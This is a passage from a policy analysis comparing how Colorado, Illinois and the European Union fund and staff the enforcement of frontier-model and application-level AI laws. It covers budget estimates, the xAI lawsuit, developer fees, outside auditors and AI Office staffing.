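Colorado's Judicial Department, which runs probation as well as the courts, asked for seven full-time-equivalent posts after SB 24-205 passed. It believed the law would apply to its probation software, which gives each person on probation a risk score. In 2025, the legislature's Joint Budget Committee gave the department half a post. As of September 2025, no other agency had received money specifically for the law's requirements. The seven posts were one department's estimate of what it would need to comply with the law, so they are not evidence of what enforcement would cost.

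The half-post probably cost about $60,661. Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2025) expected SB 25-318, a failed bill to revise the law, to cut that amount from the Judicial Department's budget. If so, legislators spent more on helping one department comply with the law than they later gave the attorney general to write rules for employers, lenders and landlords under the replacement law.

When legislators considered new AI bills in August 2025, legislative staff used the current budget as their baseline, assuming that it "reflects the amount needed" to begin carrying out SB 24-205. In 2026, they made the same assumption about the next year's budget. Agencies that needed more money were supposed to request it through the annual budget process. This convention can hide a shortage, because a later bill looks cheap if nobody estimated the full cost of the first one.

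### Delays, a lawsuit and a replacement

Companies never had to comply with SB 24-205, which was originally due to take effect on February 1, 2026. At a special session in August 2025, legislators rejected a bill to postpone it until October 2026 and instead delayed it until June 30, 2026. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) shows that the delay came with no appropriation either.

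On April 9, 2026, xAI sued in federal court to block the law. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's argument that the law violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The suit also relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The US Department of Justice joined the suit on xAI's side as part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws.

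Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction (2)* (2026) reported that Attorney General Phil Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines, instead of contesting the case immediately. Cyrus Chung, a federal magistrate judge, agreed on April 27. Under Chung's *Minute Order* (2026), Weiser may not even open an investigation under SB 24-205 or any law that replaced it in that legislative session. He also can't later pursue companies for any violation committed up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continued.

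SB 26-189 followed in May. Legislators dropped the duty of care, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. They kept a narrower set of duties, mainly notices and explanations, along with rights to correct personal data and request human review. EPIC points out that xAI had challenged many of the dropped provisions, so some or all of the company's claims may no longer matter. But Chung's order allows xAI to amend its complaint, so it could challenge the new law instead.

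### Money to write rules

The replacement law gave the attorney general's department its first money for this work. On May 4, Colorado Legislative Council Staff estimated that the department would need $100,403 and 0.8 FTE to consult the public and write rules. By the next day, the department had lowered its workload estimate, and the figures fell to $46,190 and 0.4 FTE. Employee benefits and other central costs bring the total to $56,286, for the 2026–27 budget year only. Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff reported no further change when the bill reached the House on May 7.

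The department itself lowered the estimate, so legislators aren't solely responsible for the small sum. The department may have found that the rules would take less work than it first thought, or it may have wanted to make the bill easier to pass. The money pays for writing rules, and existing staff will handle complaints.

The same lawyers also handle a chatbot law, HB 26-1263, which requires operators of conversational AI to estimate users' ages, keep sexually explicit content from minors and refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must send annual reports to the Department of Law, which the department must review and publish. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note* (2026) provides no money or staff for this, on the grounds that the extra work will be minimal.

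HB 26-1263 doesn't require the attorney general to write rules, but Weiser chose to write some, partly to clarify what the annual reports must contain. Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) puts the rules for both laws into one proceeding under the Consumer Protection Section. A joint hearing avoids some duplication, but time spent on chatbot rules still leaves the section less time for automated decisions. Two application-level laws can therefore compete with each other in a state without a frontier law.

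| Law | Purpose | Money for the attorney general | Money for agencies' own compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205 (2024) | Prevent algorithmic discrimination | None | None at first; later half a post for the Judicial Department |
| SB 25B-004 (2025) | Delay SB 24-205 | None | None |
| SB 26-189 (2026) | Replace SB 24-205 | $46,190 and 0.4 FTE for one year | None added |
| HB 26-1263 (2026) | Make chatbots safer | None | None |

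Well-designed rules could save more staff time than $46,190 would pay for. Under the October 6 draft, the state would presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person affected and the decision-maker reviewed that output and decided consistently with it. Without this presumption, investigators would have to prove that the software affected the outcome, and each case would take Weiser's department longer. The employer or lender could rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the reviewer had independently studied substantial information. Crenshaw wants Weiser to remove it because it would also apply to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the software.

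### When enforcement could begin

Weiser's department held its public hearing on the draft rules on October 26, where business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Weiser must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, the day the new duties begin. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the xAI case was still open in October and the ban on enforcement still applied.

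To illustrate how long the ban could last, suppose Weiser adopts the rules on December 31. xAI would then have 28 days, until January 28, to request an injunction. If the court refuses the request on March 31, companies' conduct through April 14 would remain exempt. The first employer the state could investigate might be one that fails to give notice on April 15. The usual 60-day period for fixing violations would then rule out a lawsuit before mid-June.

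The only funding provided with SB 26-189 ends with Colorado's budget year on June 30. On this timetable, nearly all enforcement would happen in years for which legislators have provided no extra money. If the court grants the injunction, there may be no enforcement.

Colorado will also have a new attorney general by then, because Weiser's final term ends in January 2027. Weiser has said he plans to focus on egregious and intentional violations, but his successor isn't bound by that plan and could pursue more cases or ask legislators for more staff. The court's order probably does not cover the chatbot law, so the new attorney general may be able to enforce that law first.

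### What follows from the comparison

Colorado legislators left an application-level law almost unfunded even though the state had no frontier law. This rules out the strongest version of the competition argument, that application-level laws lack money only because it goes to frontier laws. A small budget for hiring or lending rules in California, New York or Illinois is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the money went to frontier work instead.

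Colorado and California have fairly comparable chatbot laws, but only California had a frontier law. Neither Colorado's appropriations nor the California governor's budget request included money to enforce its chatbot law. The governor did request four posts for AB 853, which concerns the origin of digital content. That is ten times as many as Colorado funded for SB 26-189, while California has between six and seven times Colorado's population. The comparison is only suggestive, because California's figures were requests rather than final budgets and penalties could pay for the AB 853 posts, but it runs against the idea that a state without a frontier law will fund application-level enforcement more generously.

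A frontier law could still weaken enforcement of Colorado's application-level law by taking up staff time, though it could hardly reduce an appropriation that is due to end in July 2027. If Weiser's successor had to sue a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, the lawyers would probably come from the Consumer Protection Section, which is supposed to handle AI complaints without extra staff. When an application-level law brings in less new money, its enforcement depends more on lawyers whom a manager can reassign.

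### Other reasons for the lack of money

Colorado is only one case, and it had several other reasons to spend little. Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff reported that the 2026–27 budget package set aside $42.3 million from the general fund for bills outside the package, including $25.9 million for a bill on people with mental health disorders and $5.9 million for a possible increase in prison capacity. SB 26-189 accounted for about 0.1 percent of the total. Colorado's constitution also limits how much revenue the state may keep, which makes permanent commitments harder.

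Budget pressure can explain why nobody proposed a large AI team, but it is a less convincing reason for the final cut in the estimate, which saved $54,213, a trivial amount even in a tight year.

The xAI lawsuit gave legislators a reason to wait in 2026, because nobody knew when enforcement could start. It doesn't explain why they provided no funding in 2024, almost two years before xAI sued. The case also may not have taken much staff time so far. Chung granted the pause partly to spare both sides the cost of litigation, which they will face again if xAI files its motion in early 2027.

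Weiser's own priorities may matter too. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described him as already skeptical of the 2024 law and suggested he might choose not to enforce it. His office had also filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the federal administration between January 2025 and September 8, 2026, or about four a month, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*. Joining another state's case can take much less work than leading one, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to staff hours. Still, as in California, these lawsuits are more likely than frontier AI to strain the office's capacity.

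The most persuasive explanation for Colorado's inadequate funding is how analysts estimate the cost of new laws. In their notes on SB 24-205, HB 25-1212 and SB 26-189, they assume that companies will comply, so enforcement appears to cost almost nothing, whether the law covers a lender's software or a developer's most powerful model. Colorado would therefore probably provide too little for a frontier law as well, unless it charged developers for supervising them, as New York and Illinois plan to do.

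### Effects of frontier laws in other states

Other states' frontier laws can still affect Colorado's enforcement capacity, so the state is an imperfect example of enforcement without a frontier law. An engineer who joins New York's DIGIT is no longer available to Colorado, and a joint investigation of a frontier developer by several attorneys general could take up the time of Colorado's consumer lawyers. Colorado's investigators can also benefit from the reports that California requires developers to publish.

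Frontier laws in other states can't explain the original lack of funding, because analysts prepared the first estimate for SB 24-205 in 2024 and California did not enact the first state frontier law, SB 53, until September 2025. Later decisions are harder to separate from events elsewhere, although Colorado's analysts made much the same assumptions before and after SB 53.

Better evidence should be available from January 2028, when Colorado's attorney general must start reporting enforcement actions under SB 26-189 to the legislature each year. Researchers could compare those figures with cases under California's automated-decision rules. They would need to account for differences in how many businesses each state covers and for the months Colorado loses to the xAI lawsuit. Comparing more states, some with frontier laws and some without, would be much more reliable.

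## How Illinois divides the work among agencies and outside auditors

In Colorado, one group of consumer lawyers handles complaints about hiring software, lending software and chatbots. Illinois spreads its AI laws across more agencies. Its emergency management agency will oversee frontier developers, its Department of Human Rights handles AI in employment, and its licensing department polices AI in therapy. Frontier developers must also pay outside auditors to check them. Illinois is therefore a good place to look at whether separate agencies keep frontier safety laws and application-level laws from competing for enforcement capacity. Most of the evidence comes from the statutes, because there are no good figures on staff, backlogs and cases under each law.

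### Who does what under SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will administer the law and consult Attorney General Kwame Raoul on several tasks.

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the agency and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's main owners, its offices in the state and three people who can answer officials' questions. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, requirements for incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks also take effect in 2027. Requirements for safety frameworks and audits take effect in January 2028, and the agency's first annual report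 is due a year later.

If there are five to eight large developers, as Brookings estimates, the agency will receive five to eight disclosure statements and 20 to 32 quarterly summaries a year, plus five to eight audit reports from 2028. A few people who understood the material could read all of it. The load may grow, since Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of large developers should rise more slowly, because one company can train many models and smaller companies fall below the revenue threshold.

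The agency must also identify any federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's. This could eventually leave the agency with less to read, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

The agency doesn't handle hiring cases, so these tasks don't take investigators away from them. Its staff are more likely to set aside a developer's report to respond to a flood or tornado.

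### What the fee pays for

Under SB 315, the agency sets the fee by estimating what the law will cost to administer in the current year and charging each large developer a pro rata share, much as New York plans to do. The agency can also add any deficit from earlier years.

Suppose the agency estimates its 2027 costs at $2 million, but a serious incident raises them to $3 million. It can add the missing $1 million to developers' 2028 bills, but until then it has to find the money elsewhere, perhaps by delaying other emergency work or asking legislators for more. The statute contains no appropriation to cover such a gap and no estimate of how many people the agency will need.

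The agency may charge the fee only "for the expenses of administering this Act", so it can't use the fee to investigate employers. As with New York's charge, it is less clear whether the fee can pay for the attorney general's work. Morrison Foerster describes the fee as covering the agency's administrative costs, but the statute's wording isn't limited to the agency, and the attorney general also has administrative duties under the act. The act has no procedure for passing any of the fee to him.

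The act also does not specify which state fund will hold the fee. Legislators did name a fund for another charge on technology companies, which starts in January 2027. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Illinois End of Session Report* (2026), social media platforms will pay a monthly fee based on how many Illinois users they collect data from, and the money will go to the Common School Fund. A platform with two million such users would owe $665,000 a month, none of it reserved for supervising platforms.

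Penalties under SB 315 go to the Attorney General Court Ordered and Voluntary Compliance Payment Projects Fund. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), this fund also receives settlements and penalties from consumer-protection lawsuits. A successful frontier case could therefore help finance consumer cases, as in California, if legislators let Raoul spend the money that way. The wording seems to cover even the $1,000-a-day penalties that the emergency management agency can impose for missing statements, so imposing them would not add to the agency's own budget.

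### Employment and therapy

HB 3773, a 2024 law that amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Employers must tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and must make sure that it doesn't discriminate, according to the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026). In May 2026 the department published draft rules on the notices. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, noted that the draft would have applied to every employer covered by the state's anti-discrimination law and required notice even where the AI caused no discrimination. Employers would have had to name the product and state its purpose, the data it collects and the jobs it affects.

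The department withdrew the draft within weeks and canceled a hearing planned for June 10, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). Employers must still give notice, but they no longer know what a proper notice contains. Investigators will find it harder to prove that a vague notice breaks the law.

The frontier law, SB 315, is unlikely to have pushed the hiring rules aside, even though legislators passed it on May 29, shortly before the withdrawal. It gives the Department of Human Rights no duties, and Pritzker had not yet signed it.

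A more plausible threat to the department's capacity is a proposal by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop requiring large employers to report the demographic makeup of their workforces. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Opposing Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026), state agencies, including the Illinois department, rely on these figures to investigate discrimination. Without them, an investigator checking whether screening software rejects too many women might have to collect the comparison data herself.

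The therapy law, HB 1806, took effect when Pritzker signed it on August 1, 2025. It prohibits licensed mental health professionals from using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, according to Beecher Local's *Trump outlines AI order, calls Pritzker ‘totally unreasonable’* (2025). The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces it. Because the department licenses therapists, it already knows who they are and can discipline them, which should take fewer resources than searching for every employer that uses hiring software. But a patient may never learn that software chose her treatment, so violations could go unreported.

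Local governments could also do some of the enforcement. SB 315 stops Illinois cities from regulating frontier models but not hiring tools, so Chicago might still pass a hiring-tool law like New York City's and enforce it with its own staff.

### What still reaches the attorney general

Illinois assigns most routine frontier work and application-level work to separate agencies, but SB 315 also gives Attorney General Raoul a good deal of frontier work. Developers must report critical safety incidents to both his office and the emergency management agency, and both must review the reports. California's attorney general lost that task when legislators amended SB 53. Raoul must also advise the emergency management agency on its reporting system, equivalent federal rules and its annual report.

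Developers' safety employees can report concerns through the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. Calls should be rare because there are few such employees, but whoever answers has to recognize that a complaint about a skipped test for biological-weapons risk needs a different response from one about unpaid wages.

Only Attorney General Kwame Raoul can sue for the frontier law's main penalties. He can also sue employers over a pattern of discrimination under the Human Rights Act, and his office represents state agencies in court. A frontier lawsuit and a large hiring case could therefore need lawyers from the same office, though probably from different teams. The OpenAI case in California shows how large a frontier lawsuit can become.

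Another Illinois bill, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (HB 4705), proposed for the 2025–2026 session, would have had the attorney general run a single reporting system for incidents involving frontier models and chatbots. Many chatbot complaints or an urgent frontier report could then have delayed work on the other. SB 315 avoids this problem because it doesn't cover chatbots.

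Federal lawsuits could take up more of Raoul's time than enforcing either kind of law. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the US Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Illinois had at least half a dozen AI laws before SB 315, according to IPM Newsroom's *Illinois leaders ‘won’t back down’ following Trump’s order limiting AI regulation*. Raoul's office would have to defend any of them, so a federal challenge to the frontier law might occupy its lawyers before he had brought any cases under it.

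The agencies also depend on the same state budget. State of Illinois' *Executive Order 2025-05* (2025), on managing the 2025–26 budget and building reserves, covered the governor's agencies but exempted the attorney general. It therefore applied to the departments handling employment and therapy as well as the emergency management agency. Once developers pay for frontier supervision, that supervision should add little pressure to the state budget unless it costs more than the agency estimated.

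Senior officials' attention is harder to divide than money. On September 22, 2026, Pritzker created an AI Cabinet of outside experts and agency leaders to advise the state on AI risks. *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation* (Carson, 2026) reports that its members are unpaid and will work on proposals through 2027. The press release reproduced in *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards* (Miller, 2026) lists leaders from emergency management and professional licensing, but none from the Department of Human Rights. The department therefore has fewer meetings to attend, but the agency that oversees hiring software also has no guaranteed place when the cabinet decides which AI problems matter most.

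### Whether outside auditors save the state work

From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its safety framework and met its publication duties, and may see unredacted documents. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

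Audit reports could save investigators a lot of time, because the hardest part of a frontier case is finding out what the company did. In the earlier example of an office with ten investigators, a frontier case took 6,000 hours and each complaint about hiring or lending software took 200. If an audit report cut the frontier case to 4,000 hours, the office could handle ten more complaints.

But audits may also produce more cases. Without an audit, the attorney general might never learn that a developer had skipped a test. An audit that reveals the skipped test shortens the investigation but creates a case the office wouldn't otherwise have had. That is good for safety, though it may not free anyone to work on hiring complaints.

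Trial audits may keep some problems from ever reaching the state. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers consider one before the audit requirement begins. If a company finds and fixes a weakness in 2027, officials will not have to pursue it in 2028.

The state has few ways to check the auditors. They must have no financial interest in the developer, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with frontier-safety experts. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, but it chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. No state agency has to approve or license auditors, and the act sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work. Raoul could argue that an audit by a conflicted or unqualified firm doesn't satisfy the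 law, but his staff would have to investigate the auditor to prove it.

Financial auditing had a similar weakness. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Illinois has not created a comparable board for AI auditors.

Officials may also struggle to judge an audit from the copy they receive, because the developer can redact trade secrets and security details. The developer can also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying, so there may be few working papers to consult later. Developers don't have to hand over unredacted reports routinely, but the act exempts any in the state's possession from public-records requests. This suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during an investigation.

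The act also does not require anyone in state government to read the audits. The agency and Raoul must review incident reports, but they only have to receive the audit reports, so an understaffed office could file them unread and still comply.

The audits also leave gaps. They cover the section of the act on frameworks and publication, but not the section that requires developers to report incidents. An auditor would examine a developer's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, because those belong in its framework, but need not check that the developer reported every incident to the state. Because developers write their own frameworks, a company with weak safety standards could also pass easily.

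New York City's hiring law also requires independent audits, but the city still had to check whether employers had obtained and published them, and it missed most of the possible violations that state auditors later found. Checking should be easier in Illinois, which has a handful of registered developers to check instead of thousands of unknown employers.

Auditing firms will also need the kind of specialists that state agencies struggle to hire. If the firms can pay more, Illinois may find it harder to recruit someone who can judge their reports. The state would then save on technical staff but depend heavily on the auditors' honesty.

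### Private lawsuits in place of state staff

Illinois already has a privacy law that needs almost no state investigators, because people can sue violators themselves. The Biometric Information Privacy Act, which dates to 2008 according to the technology publication Built In, requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. Someone who sues can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself.

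These fixed sums make large cases attractive to private lawyers. If an employer negligently collects fingerprints from 10,000 workers without consent, a class action could seek $10 million. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its use of facial recognition in photographs. The state pays for judges and courtrooms, but private lawyers find the clients, gather the evidence and bear the risk of losing. In 2024 legislators limited each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way, because separate damages for every scan could have become enormous.

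The table shows which AI laws let private lawyers do similar work.

| Law | Subject | Main state enforcer | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | Emergency management agency; attorney general | Not for safety duties |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | Attorney general in each state | Not for safety duties |
| Illinois HB 3773 | AI in employment | Department of Human Rights | Yes |
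| Illinois HB 1806 | AI in therapy | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | No express right |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions | Attorney general | No new right |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | No special agency | Yes |

HB 3773 has no enforcement scheme of its own. According to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, people can use the Human Rights Act's existing routes, by filing a charge or suing in an Illinois circuit court. But they must normally file a charge with the Department of Human Rights before suing, so even cases that private lawyers eventually handle will take some of the department's time.

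Private lawyers will probably bring fewer cases about hiring software than about fingerprints. A worker knows that she pressed her finger on a scanner, but a job applicant may not know that software rejected her. She may also need to pay an expert to show that the software treated one group worse than another, and the Human Rights Act provides no fixed damages to make that expense worthwhile. A bill awaiting Pritzker's signature in July 2026 would have strengthened the legal basis for such cases by writing disparate-impact standards into the act (Miletich, *Illinois civil rights safeguard bill awaits Pritzker's signature*). Under these standards, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the employer didn't intend the harm.

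Frontier laws are much less suited to private enforcement, because a skipped safety test may injure nobody until a catastrophe happens. Retaliation is a partial exception, because SB 315 amends the state's Whistleblower Act to cover reports of SB 315 violations. An employee whom a developer punishes for such a report may be able to sue.

Pritzker's AI Cabinet will also consider strict liability, which would make AI companies pay for certain harms even if they had taken reasonable care. This might persuade developers to test their models more thoroughly. But people could sue only after they were harmed, so officials would still have to read the safety reports.

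## How the European Union staffs the supervision of models and applications

Illinois gives most routine frontier and application-level work to separate agencies, but one attorney general can end up handling lawsuits over both. The European Union separates the work further. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models with money from the EU budget, while authorities in the 27 member states will supervise most high-risk systems with money from their national budgets, so an investigation of OpenAI in Brussels can't take an inspector away from a hiring-software case in Madrid.

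But the AI Office also does a good deal of application-level work, and amendments in 2026 gave it more. Any competition for staff is most likely within that office.

### Where the two kinds of work meet

Besides supervising models, the AI Office writes guidance on the whole AI Act and helps member states apply it consistently, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Two of the office's six units, the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit, do most of the enforcement. The other four work on subjects such as robotics, innovation policy and health.

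The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 amendments, lists 12 sets of guidelines that the Commission was preparing. Most explain the rules for high-risk systems, such as which systems count as high-risk and how their providers should report serious incidents. None deals mainly with the safety duties of model developers.

The amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model developed by the company itself or its corporate group. The second is systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, which have extra duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) because they have so many users. The change took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

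CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, certain listed high-risk uses, and systems for law enforcement, border control, financial institutions and the courts. The table applies these rules to some typical systems.

| AI system | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that a developer builds on its own model | AI Office |
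| AI feature of a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Résumé screener that a start-up builds on another company's model | National authority |
| AI component of a medical device | National authority |
| Credit-scoring software at a bank | National authority |
| System that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The office also gained new powers to investigate the systems it supervises. Providers of any high-risk systems among them must report serious incidents directly to the office, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains. Under the Commission's proposal, the office would also run an EU-level "sandbox" from 2028, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision.

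Much of this work can concern one company, as ChatGPT shows. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and its underlying models, while a separate Commission team enforces the DSA. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments. She points out that a developer's AI Act documents can inform the assessment that the DSA requires. The two laws can support each other in this way if staff have time to read the documents.

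The Commission estimated that the new supervision and the sandbox would take 53 full-time-equivalent staff, 15 of whom it could supply by "internal redeployment". This is the clearest official sign in Europe of staff being moved for one kind of AI work, in this case applications. The Commission did not say which teams would lose them. If all 15 came from the two enforcement units, those units would lose about a fifth of the 71 people they had in August 2026, but model supervision would lose nobody if they came from the robotics unit.

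### How many people the AI Office has

In May 2024, the Commission said the AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took about two years to reach that number. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, counted around 85 staff in December 2024, of whom only about 30 were working on the act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024).

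By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but in mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, quotes her as saying that over 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit.

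Most of the office's staff don't enforce the act, so staffing figures for its two enforcement units are more useful than its total headcount. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the units had 71 people combined around August 1, 2026, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts across both during 2027.

| Date | Whole AI Office | Enforcement staff | Source |
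|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 working on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in AI Safety | Pisonero Hernández |
| About August 1, 2026 | No figure | 71 in AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance | Politis |
| During 2027 (expected) | No figure | About 40 more posts across both units | Politis |

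Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models, perhaps because of a different date or way of counting. On either figure, Regulation and Compliance had roughly 30 to 35 people, who have to investigate developers and probably also handle most of the legal guidance on high-risk systems.

Outside estimates of what the office needs are much higher. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for model supervision alone by 2030 (Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026)). Eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter in September 2026 (AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026)).

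If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. That would be 49 short of Pour Demain's target even if all of them worked only on models. These targets come from people who want stronger enforcement, and nobody yet knows how much work a typical year will bring. But the Commission has accepted a similar scale elsewhere. Virkkunen promised that the team enforcing the DSA would reach 200 people by the end of 2025.

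The 40 posts may also add less to model supervision than they seem to. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 people for its new duties and could redeploy 15, leaving 38 to recruit. If the posts planned for 2027 are mainly those 38, nearly all the growth will go to supervising chatbots and other applications. This is only a possibility, since Politis does not connect the two figures, but Christoph also expected the new responsibilities to make the staffing problem worse.

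### Why hiring is slow

Transformer reported that recent AI Office job postings offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, and that EU staff pay little tax. These are good salaries by most European standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales prevent it from offering much more to a candidate it particularly wants.

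Recruitment also takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. According to Politis, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had been appointed by August 2026.

Commission staff must also be EU citizens, and informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities narrows the choice further. Siddhi Pal, who studies the AI workforce at interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Many of the best-qualified people move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

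The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has grown much faster. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can also pay above usual civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs.

Money and hiring rules explain the British institute's growth better than its freedom to concentrate on models does. The institute has no AI law to enforce and no high-risk systems to supervise, but an AI Office that supervised only models would still have to follow the Commission's pay scales and recruit EU citizens. The institute also competes directly with the AI Office for the same people, and at least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025.

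Slow hiring does make redeployment more disruptive, though, because the office may need most of a year to replace a model evaluator it moves to chatbot supervision.

### Whether both kinds of work need the same experts

Most of the AI Safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A national authority that checks AI in medical devices needs different people, who understand how those devices fail and harm patients.

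National governments have often chosen authorities that already know the sector they will supervise. Finland's choices include its Energy Authority and Medicines Agency, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how member states carry out the AI Act. Such bodies can train their existing inspectors to examine AI and don't have to outbid the AI Office for experts on weapons risks.

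The overlap is greater in Italy, where the National Cybersecurity Agency supervises AI systems and may want some of the same security specialists. Ireland is trying to pool more general AI skills. Its AI Office, established in July 2026, gives other Irish regulators access to technical expertise (McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*). Fifteen Irish bodies supervise AI systems, so sharing experts should be cheaper than hiring an engineer for each.

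A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Commission's supervision of models, and the AI Act also lets national authorities call on them. If a case about a model developer and one about a high-risk application needed the same panel member in the same month, one would have to wait, though with 60 members this should seldom happen.

The AI Office can probably move its legal staff between supervising models and supervising applications more easily than it can move its engineers. A lawyer who knows the AI Act can draft guidance on hiring software one month and a request to OpenAI the next. The two kinds of work are therefore more likely to compete for staff in the Regulation and Compliance unit than in the AI Safety unit.

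### How ready national authorities are

Each member state had to name two kinds of authority by August 2, 2025. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems and acts against those that break the rules. A notifying authority approves the organizations that test and certify certain systems before sale.

Many governments missed the deadline. As of June 17, 2026, more than ten months later, nine of the 27 had named both authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. Twelve had named one or had announced or proposed their choices, and six had named neither. Germany and France were among the twelve because their parliaments had not yet passed the necessary laws.

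*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), published on September 1, maps 72 regulatory bodies, including 41 market surveillance authorities, across 30 countries (the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The map includes Austrian and Belgian bodies that the Future of Life Institute had described in June as expected choices, so it is a better guide to the system governments plan to build than to how much of it is working.

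Even when a country has named its AI Act authorities, people may have nowhere to complain. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark among the nine countries that had named both authorities, which Denmark did under a law in force since August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* reported on August 6, 2026 that Denmark had no national supervisor or complaint route for the Act's new transparency rules. This may be because the 2025 law doesn't cover those rules.

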